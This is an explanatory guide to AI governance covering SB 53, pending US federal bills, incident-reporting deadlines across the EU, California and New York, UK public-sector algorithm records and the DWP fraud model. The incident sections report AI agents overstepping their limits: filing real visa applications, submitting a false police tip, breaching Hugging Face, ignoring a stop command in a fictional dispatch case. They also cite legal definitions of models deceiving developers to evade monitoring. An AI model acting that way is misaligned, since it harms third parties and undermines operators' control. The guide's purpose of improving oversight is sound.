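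SB 53 lets developers write the standards they report against. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the US Senate to have the government set binding standards instead, arguing that transparency falls short without them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

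Supporters reply that publication turns a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to hold companies publicly accountable for years of commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench bad policy, and that the companies have much of the technical expertise. It proposes that developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and that government bodies verify it.

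The reply is right about precise promises. If Wrenfield promises in its framework that an outside team will test every model for ten days, and then allows only four, the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that anyone was harmed. But a promise such as "we will seek outside input where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. The law therefore gives developers a reason to prefer vague promises, and a developer that finds a precise one inconvenient can change it and publish the new version up to 30 days later.

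There is no clear evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks weaker. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes weakened a commitment in three revisions before the law took effect, compared with 72% in five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show an effect in either direction.

Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether governments know enough to set standards now. Governments probably know enough to require a measurable threshold for each risk and a minimum period of outside testing. Developers could still design the tests, but they could no longer avoid breaching their commitments by keeping them vague.

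### US government access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has already kept models off the market. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes these events in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026).

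Developers cannot look up how the framework works because officials would not disclose details, The Information reported in early November in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework". If Wrenfield plans a release for 1 March 2027, it should be ready to give access by 30 January and have a plan for a delay. Giving officials the model for evaluation does not trigger SB 53's transparency report.

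The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three federal proposals

As of early December 2026, three main proposals on frontier models are pending in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Wrenfield would still have to keep its California framework if one passed.

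| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | Government safety standards, which also apply to internal use |

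The FRONTIER Act has changed since Reps. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July. The original version would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It included model cards, risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with requirements that varied by developer size. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

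The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, responds most directly to the objection that companies write their own standards. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

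Maloy is the bill's only Republican sponsor. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately.

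## Reporting incidents to authorities

A company files an incident report to notify an authority that an AI system has caused harm or has behaved in a way that could. It usually has to do this within days, before anyone knows the cause, so staff need to learn the reporting steps beforehand.

| Step | What to do | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Monitor the system, and give customers and outsiders a way to report problems | Victims can reach only a sales chatbot |
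| 2. Decide | Compare the event with each legal definition, and record the answer even if it is no | Staff wait for proof of the cause |
| 3. Preserve evidence | Copy the logs, the settings and the exact version | An engineer fixes the fault and overwrites the evidence |
| 4. Send a first report | State what you know, what you don't know and when you will write again | The company guesses at a cause and has to retract it |
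| 5. Investigate | Reconstruct the events, find the root cause and correct it | The investigation stops at "human error" |
| 6. Follow up | Send updates and a final report, and tell the people affected | Nobody corrects the first report |

Much of this comes from cybersecurity. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, adapts cybersecurity practices to AI agents that overstep their limits during training or testing. It recommends severity scores, drills and a channel for reports from outsiders, all of which would suit Brackenfold too.

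The EU AI Act's *Article 73* also requires a provider to inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Brackenfold could switch Shortlist off at once, but it should save a copy before anyone edits the tool's instructions to the model.

### What counts as an incident

#### The EU

A serious incident under the AI Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025 to help. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident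 or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the four outcomes.

Suppose Shortlist starts marking down women after an update, and the Irish supermarket chain rejects 40 of them. Brackenfold may need months to learn whether a court would call this unlawful discrimination, but its duty to report arises once a causal link is reasonably likely. If customers in Ireland, France and Germany all used the faulty version, this might also be a "widespread infringement", which cuts the deadline from 15 days to two.

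Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not specify a number of days, but the code of practice does, and it sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

#### California and New York

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

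- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

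The last item is the only one that can apply before anyone has been hurt, but it doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that New York adopted the same definition after an earlier version had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

#### Federal guidance

The three US agencies use a much broader term, "control incident", for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The actions need not cause harm. The agencies don't count an attacker tricking the agent as the primary cause of a control incident. A "control near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

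*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that appears to fit. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and over time filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

### Deadlines

| Rule | Event | Latest first report | Clock starts when the company |
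|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | 2 days | Becomes aware of the incident |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same |
| EU code, models with systemic risk | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
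| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers the risk |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that one has occurred |
| EU and UK data protection law | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Becomes aware of the breach |

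The EU periods are maximums, and Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it establishes a causal link or finds one reasonably likely. California's statute counts its 15 days from the discovery of the incident, although a California State Assembly committee analysis counts them from the incident.

California has required all frontier developers to report incidents since 1 January 2026, including those too small to need a safety framework. The EU requirement for models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025, although providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. New York's requirement starts on 1 January 2027.

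The start date for high-risk systems is less clear. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and, like the right to an explanation, is not in the postponed chapter. But the rules that classify a tool as high-risk are in that chapter. Brackenfold therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027, though a death would justify a report even before then.

The UK has no general equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 44 UK provisions on general-purpose AI, of which only two concern serious incidents.

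In the United States, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that visa applications prompted the announcement. But under the agencies' guidance, published a week later, notifying the government is voluntary, and the official in charge is still designing the process. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

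### One event, six reports

Suppose Calderbrook, a fictional Irish company, sells an ambulance dispatch system that runs on Wrenfield's frontier model. Emergency dispatch is a listed use, so the system is high-risk.

On Saturday 8 January 2028, the system diverts an ambulance from a man with chest pains, who dies. It keeps reassigning ambulances for 11 minutes after a dispatcher tells it to stop, and it posts 30 patients' addresses on a public website. The ambulance service works out what happened and tells both companies at 09:00 on Monday 10 January. Two Californian counties use another company's dispatch tool built on the same model.

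| Latest first report | Who reports to whom | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 11 January, 09:00 | Wrenfield to a suitable public safety agency in California | The same fault could kill someone there, so the 24-hour rule applies |
| Thursday 13 January, 09:00 | The ambulance service to the Irish data protection authority | 72 hours from learning of the leaked addresses |
| Saturday 15 January, 15:00 | Wrenfield to New York's new office | Wrenfield determines on Wednesday at 15:00 that it lost control of the model |
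| Thursday 20 January | Calderbrook to the Irish market surveillance authority | 10 days, because someone died |
| Thursday 20 January | Wrenfield to the AI Office | 10 days, because someone died |
| Tuesday 25 January | Wrenfield to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |

The times are in Irish time, so Wrenfield's first deadline falls at 01:00 in California. If the failure also caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, both EU reports on the death are due by Wednesday. Nobody can rule that out on Monday morning, so both companies should work to the Wednesday deadline. A dispatcher may have linked the death to the system on Saturday, in which case an authority could count the reporting period from that day.

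New York's reporting deadline is the only one that depends on a conclusion. The 72 hours run from the determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer could gain time by delaying that determination, so Wrenfield should record when it first suspected a loss of control and what it did next.

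#### The first report

None of these rules requires the company to know the cause when it first reports an incident. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, California's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York requires the same four items. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report and complete it later.

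Here is a bad first report from Calderbrook:

> A technical issue briefly affected one customer. We have no evidence that our system caused any harm.

On Monday morning the second sentence may be true only because nobody has looked. A better version is:

> On 8 January, version 2.4 of our dispatch system diverted an ambulance from a patient, who died. It kept reassigning ambulances for 11 minutes after a dispatcher told it to stop. We learned of this at 09:00 on 10 January. We suspect that the diversion contributed to the death but have not established this. We do not know why the stop command failed. We switched the system off for all customers at 09:40 and have saved its logs. We will write again by 17 January.

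Wrenfield knows less, because it may not have Calderbrook's logs. If an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the New York memo allows the developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in its report.

The follow-up takes much longer. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's schedule for models is an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. If Wrenfield first reports on 12 January and resolves the problem on 1 March, its first update is due by 9 February and its final report by 30 April. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the code in which reports were to include the chain of events, as far as the company could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis that covered the model's outputs. To give a root cause, Wrenfield would have to find out whether the stop command reached the model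 and what the model did with it, because reporting that the command failed would not be enough.

### The OECD framework and public databases

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents so that countries can compare them. Comparison is difficult if one country records the severity of the harm and another records only the name of the company. The framework lists 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, including details of the harm, the people affected and the AI system. It creates no duty to report and sets no deadlines. The European Commission says it wants its own approach to align with the framework.

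The OECD uses "incident" for an event in which AI leads to harm, and "hazard" for an event in which AI could plausibly lead to harm. A database that mixed the two would make it hard to tell whether AI was causing more harm or people were noticing more close calls.

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, both draw on news articles, and databases like these mostly hold high-level information. This information is enough to learn what kinds of failure have happened before. Brackenfold could search for cases involving hiring tools and check that its risk file covers each kind of failure it finds.

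These databases can't show how often AI fails. Suppose one lists 50 incidents with customer-service chatbots in one year and 100 the next, while the number of conversations triples. The rate of listed incidents per conversation has fallen by a third, even though the count has doubled. The count might also rise because journalists are paying more attention. News stories seldom contain the logs needed to find a cause, and a rejected job applicant can't tell a journalist that software ranked her if she never learns that it did.

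### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

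| Definition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | No | None of the four outcomes followed |
| Critical safety incident in California or New York | No | Nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive its developer to evade control |
| Control incident in the US guidance | Arguably | The model went beyond what Anthropic intended, but it had instructions to carry out tasks on the page |
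| OECD incident | Probably not | The tip caused no known harm |
| OECD hazard | Probably | A false tip could have diverted detectives |

The control-incident test depends on whether the action was uninstructed and significant. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have, so the company regards such actions as outside the task. Anthropic also reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The US guidance could not have required a report in any case, because it is voluntary and came out after Anthropic had told the police.

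A stricter definition would not have helped the police much, because nearly all the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, when no reporting deadline applied. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, and the full gap was 81 days. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September. If that was 25 September, a 15-day deadline like California's would have fallen on 10 October, and Anthropic would have met it by three days.

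### Under-reporting and near misses

Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a security test in 2026, other developers looked for similar events and quickly found some. A reporting deadline doesn't make a company search its logs, and may discourage it from doing so. In the Philadelphia case, a duty to review logs from agent tests within, say, seven days would have helped more than a shorter reporting deadline. Matias and Zhang also call for independent reporting on open models and agents, because people can run these on their own computers, where the original developer may not see what happens.

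Narrow definitions are the other main reason incidents go unreported. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Hoefer argues for including near misses in incident reporting because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than what failed once in an accident. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

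The practical objection to reporting every near miss is the volume. A developer that runs a million agent tasks a week, with a near miss in one of every 10,000, would have 100 to report each week. At two hours per report, reading them would occupy five officials full-time for that developer alone. Monthly totals by type, with full reports only on the worst cases, would be more manageable.

Companies also worry that a candid report will be used against them, because it may state what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which are facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to aviation, where reporting systems offer limited immunity from enforcement so that people aren't afraid to report safety problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or credit for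 good faith, for companies that disclose near misses. The White House task force has recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an agency can remove a pilot's name and still publish a useful account. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a description of the failure could identify the company. Immunity makes more sense for near misses than for injuries, since an injured person needs the facts to claim compensation.

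Confidential reports can still help if someone publishes the lessons. CalMatters (2025) reports that Californians cannot get incident reports through records requests, and that even legislators may receive redacted versions. The public will have to rely on the Office of Emergency Services' annual report, first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). If that report contains few incidents, the reason may be the narrow definition of an incident, which even the Hugging Face breach did not meet.

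## Publishing records of AI used by public bodies

Several governments publish information about the AI their own staff use, because someone who needs benefits can't go to another provider, as a job applicant who dislikes an employer's ranking software can. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from November 2021, is one of the most detailed schemes. Public bodies fill in a template for each tool, and anyone can read the records on the government's website, GOV.UK. The EU's database of high-risk systems will serve part of the same purpose.

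### Which bodies and tools need a record

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires all UK government departments to publish records. It also requires this of arm's-length bodies, which do government work at some distance from ministers, if they provide public services or routinely deal with the public. HM Land Registry must therefore publish records, but the National Infrastructure Commission probably need not. The standard is only a recommendation for councils and police forces.

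Murray (2025) told Parliament in a ministerial answer, *Public Sector*, that the duty covers all arm's-length bodies. The policy covers fewer bodies, so a body that is unsure whether it is covered should follow the policy.

A tool needs a record if it deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. It doesn't have to make the decision, since scoring or sorting cases is enough, and it doesn't have to be AI, since complex statistical models count too. What matters most is how staff use it:

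| Needs a record | Does not need one |
|---|---|
| Reading handwriting on application forms | Reading handwriting in an archive |
| Checking a passport applicant's face against a photograph | Unlocking an official's work phone by face |
| Summarising responses to a public consultation | Summarising an internal meeting |
| Scoring people's priority for a service | Forecasting total demand for the service |
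| A chatbot on a public website | A chatbot for internal IT support |

If a department bought Shortlist, Brackenfold's ranking tool, to choose whom to interview, it would need to publish a record of the tool. General office assistants are harder to classify. The policy excludes ad hoc use, such as an official using Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting. But if caseworkers routinely use Copilot to summarise benefit claims, it influences decisions and needs a record.

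The duty starts when a tool reaches the pilot stage. When a public body retires a tool, it should change the record's status to "Retired" and leave the record online, because people may still want to challenge old decisions.

### Writing and clearing a record

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), suggests a process along these lines:

1. The department's single point of contact lists the tools in scope and finds someone to lead each record.
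2. The lead collects facts from the staff who use the tool, the data scientists and any supplier.
3. The lead fills in the template, which takes most teams three to five hours once they have the information.
4. Legal, data ethics, communications and senior staff clear the record.
5. The lead sends it to the team that runs the standard, now part of the Government Digital Service, for publication.

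Suppliers can delay the second step if they first hear of the record after signing the contract. The department should mention the record in the invitation to tender and ask Brackenfold for test results at that stage.

Here is a bad entry on human review:

> There is always a human in the loop.

A better one is:

> A recruiter reads every application that scores 60 or more, and a random tenth of the rest. Between April and September 2026, recruiters overruled the score for 31 of 2,400 applicants.

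To decide what to withhold, the department considers how it would respond to a request for the full record under the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act. It publishes the full record except for any details it would remove from that response. It should publish nothing only if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists.

A less detailed answer is usually better than an empty field. For example, a department can describe the type of data without naming each source. Claims of commercial secrecy need particular care, because a supplier could use them to justify withholding almost anything technical. The relevant exemption is section 43 of the FOI Act, although one passage of the policy mistakenly cites section 23, which concerns the security services.

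### The record of a fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and since 2021 a machine-learning model has flagged requests that may be fraudulent. DWP's record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, was published on 16 December 2025.

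| Part of the record | What DWP discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the tool is for | A contact email |
| Owner | The team and the senior owner's job title; no outside supplier | Nothing important |
| Reasons for using it | 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024/25; the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection | The fraud rate in either group, and the tool's cost |
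| Use in decisions | An employee decides on each flagged request; claimants can appeal as usual | How many requests the model flags, and what training staff need |
| Tool and model | It uses claim data to estimate the probability of fraud | Architecture, version and datasets |
| Development data | A link to a fairness assessment | All eight other fields |
| Data in daily use | It comes from Universal Credit | How DWP processes, stores and shares it |
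| Risks | DWP has "minimal concerns" about discrimination | Any specific risk |

DWP withheld 17 of the 51 fields, each time citing section 31 of the FOI Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime.

A claimant whose advance is late can learn from the record that a model may have flagged her request, that a person makes the decision, and that she can apply again if she is refused. Flagged requests that staff approve take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. But she can't learn which details raise the risk score, or whether the model flagged her request. The employee who handles it doesn't know whether it was flagged either, because DWP mixes flagged requests with randomly chosen ones to reduce bias.

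She also can't tell how often the model is wrong, because the record doesn't give the share of randomly chosen requests that are fraudulent. If that share is 1%, a model that does three times as well as random selection is right for 3% of the people it flags, and the other 97% are honest. If the share is 20%, the model is right for 60%.

The most useful facts are in the linked fairness assessment from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to reject flagged requests from non-UK nationals. The model also flagged people in some age groups more often than 35- to 44-year-olds, but was right about them less often. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it.

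Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP tested, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. The assessment therefore can't show whether the model treats people differently by race, sex or disability. According to the record, DWP retrains the model if an assessment finds disparities, but the record doesn't mention that an assessment had found disparities about five months earlier.

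The record claims "measurable savings" but gives no figure. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP's most senior official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. That is at most about £710 per rejected request. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool.

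### From six records to 125

The standard was voluntary at first, and few bodies used it. In February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. Public bodies had therefore published only six in the first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

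The fraud model shows how long a department could avoid disclosing its use of AI. The Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes DWP's accounts for 2021–22 as the first confirmation that it used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. By then the charity had made many FOI requests. In April 2025, more than a year after the standard became compulsory, a minister told Parliament that DWP was still finalising its records (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*).

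The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope. However, the list of these tools dates from March 2025, so it leaves out newer ones. It also leaves out arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department overlooked.

Calculating a compliance rate requires an independent count of tools. When an MP asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, answered by referring to the standard. The National Audit Office's 2024 report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* found that 37% of the bodies that answered a survey had deployed AI, but some of those tools would not need a record.

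There are some signs that records are missing. The National Archives, which the policy names as in scope, refused an FOI request to name its AI tools, saying this could help criminals. The request covered every AI tool, including office software, so the refusal does not prove that a record is missing. The campaign group Big Brother Watch describes further DWP models that look for undeclared savings, long stays abroad, wrong housing costs and undisclosed partners. In July 2025 DWP called the advances model its only machine-learning model deployed at scale in live service, but the duty to publish records also covers pilots.

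### Who reads the records

Few claimants will ever look for a record, so BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of public attitudes that informed the standard, predicted that the records would have only a slight effect on understanding and trust. Participants expected journalists and researchers to read the records for them and raise any concerns. Journalists do sometimes read them. For example, PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) used a new record to report on a tool that checks about two million messages a month for signs that a claimant may be at risk.

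Expert readers still have to find the records that matter. The public list, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes both a mortgage repayment calculator and software that compares the faces of people on probation with photographs on file. Readers can filter the list by organisation, region or stage of development, but not by how much harm a tool could do.

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Its published summary says the service analysed existing records and gained insights for future reporting. The summary gives no sample size, measures or results, so it is not evidence that the records work.

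Analysing the records can show whether they are clear and complete, but the service would have to test readers to learn whether the records improve their understanding. It could give 400 people the DWP record and another 400 a two-line description, then ask both groups who decides on an advance. A test of this size would usually detect a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%. Trust alone is a poor measure of success, because someone who reads the fairness assessment has good reason to trust the model less.

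### Four other designs

| Country | What the public sees | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A detailed record of each tool | The department clears it; the Government Digital Service gives feedback |
| Canada | Answers to a questionnaire, with a score and impact level | The department; an expert reviewer from Level II upwards |
| United States | A short entry for each use in an annual inventory | The agency; the White House budget office collects the inventories |
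| Netherlands | An entry on each algorithm's purpose, legal basis, risks and human involvement | The body that publishes it |
| Australia | One general statement per agency | The agency |

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the only one of these that uses answers to set a risk level with its own requirements. Departments answer 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation before they automate a decision. The risk score determines the level, from I to IV, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

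If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%. Suppose a system for work permits scores 56%, which is Level III. With 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 47.6%, which is Level II, and the system can decide without a person. With 79%, the system stays at Level III. A department that fills in its own questionnaire therefore has an incentive to look for the extra points it needs to reach 80%.

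Canada's published records of government AI had poor coverage for years. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a list of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, when the official site had only 18 assessments. Many of the 303 tools did not need an assessment, because the requirement covers only automated decisions about people or businesses. In November 2025 the government added a broader register with more than 400 AI systems.

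The American inventories cover many more uses, but in less detail. The 2024 editions listed more than 1,700 uses, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list theirs. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps or errors in the inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies.

The clearest test of a register's completeness was in the Netherlands, whose register opened in December 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used and compared the answers with the register. In October 2024 it reported 433 systems, only 5% of them in the register. Registration was not legally required, and some of the systems were experiments. The UK's National Audit Office could make the same comparison by asking public bodies to list their AI tools in its next survey.

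Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, from the university research centre ADM+S, reports that six months after the February 2025 deadline, researchers could easily find statements for only 29 of 224 agencies. A deeper search found 101, or 45%. The compliance rate was probably somewhat higher, because the 224 included agencies for which a statement is only recommended.

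A statement can also meet every requirement but reveal little. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*, part of a website that tracks changes to the statements, finds all eight required elements in that agency's statement, including its reasons for using AI and a public contact. But the elements describe the agency rather than its tools, so a person may not be able to learn from a statement which software handled her case. *AI Transparency in Practice*, by Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, recommends a central website, a list of the agencies that must comply, consequences for those that don't, and a standard that agencies can't meet with empty phrases.

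The example of Australia's information regulator shows why someone should check public bodies' statements about their AI use. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records that in October 2026 the regulator replaced a claim that it used no AI with a list of uses. The regulator left the date of the update as "XXXXX".

### Gaming, security and workload

If the Department for Work and Pensions disclosed that its model treats requests made within an hour of opening a bank account as suspicious, fraudsters would wait longer to avoid detection. The official guidance accepts this concern about evasion but expects departments to deal with it mainly by giving less technical detail. It gives less weight to concerns about hacking, because "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence" and a tool that a general description could put at risk probably needs fixing anyway.

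DWP's history weakens its case for secrecy, because it withheld the kind of information the public most needed. The Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that the department refused to give details of an earlier fairness analysis on the grounds that they would help fraudsters understand the model. In July 2025 the department published a new analysis, which revealed the problems with age and nationality.

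Some of the 17 withheld fields are easier to defend than others. The model's architecture might help a determined fraudster, but it is hard to see how the approximate amount of training data would, or whether DWP has an agreement to share data. DWP gives the same few words in every case, "Withheld under FOI Act - S31". For a fraud model, a better entry on the datasets would be:

> We trained the model on past requests and the decisions staff made about them. We do not list the individual details it uses, because applicants could change them to avoid a check (section 31). We concluded that the risk of fraud outweighs claimants' interest in knowing what counts against them.

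Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework", because nobody can appeal against an exemption under the standard. But anyone can request the full internal record under the FOI Act, then take a refusal to the Information Commissioner and a tribunal. This can take many months, so it would be better for an independent reviewer to see the full record before publication. The guidance already advises bodies to complete a record even when they can't publish any of it.

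Workload is a weaker objection. Writing all 125 records took about 625 hours at five hours each, or roughly four months' work for one person. Collecting the facts and getting clearance take extra time, but a department that doesn't know who owns a tool or how well it works has to find out anyway.

The standard could still use that time better. A mortgage calculator needs a record of only a few lines, while a tool that affects someone's income, home or liberty needs a full record and an outside check of anything withheld. If the choice depended on what the tool can do to a person, rather than on a questionnaire score like Canada's, it would be harder for a department to get a tool into the lighter category by choosing its answers.

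## Using self-assessment tools and official guidance

Governments and researchers offer free tools for much of this work, but each covers only part of it. A company can't tell from a questionnaire about its management whether its hiring tool treats women fairly, or from a chatbot test which laws apply to the chatbot.

| Job | Free resource | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which rules apply | The EU's AI Act Service Desk and information platform | Running; the compliance checker is a beta version |
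| Check management practice | The UK's AI Management Essentials | Dropped in February 2026; only a draft exists |
| Choose a technique | The UK's introduction to AI assurance and portfolio of techniques; the OECD's catalogue of tools | General guidance and lists of examples |
| Organise risk work | The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency | Voluntary; first published in January 2023 |
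| Test a system | Singapore's AI Verify and Starter Kit | Starter Kit 1.0 came out in January 2026 |

### What three of the tools involve

The European Commission's compliance checker is a questionnaire about the AI Act. Project Moonshot is testing software from Singapore, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use it. PASTA, a research tool, uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with several laws (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026).

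| | Compliance checker | Project Moonshot | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's role, and the system's purpose, sector and location | Access to the application and to a second model that judges its answers | A description of the system in 23 short sections |
| Steps | Answer questions that depend on earlier answers | Choose a risk and a number of prompts, then run the test | Fill in the description, choose the laws, generate a report |
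| Output | A risk level, likely duties and links to articles | A grade from A to E and a downloadable report | Scores, a heatmap of problems and suggested fixes |
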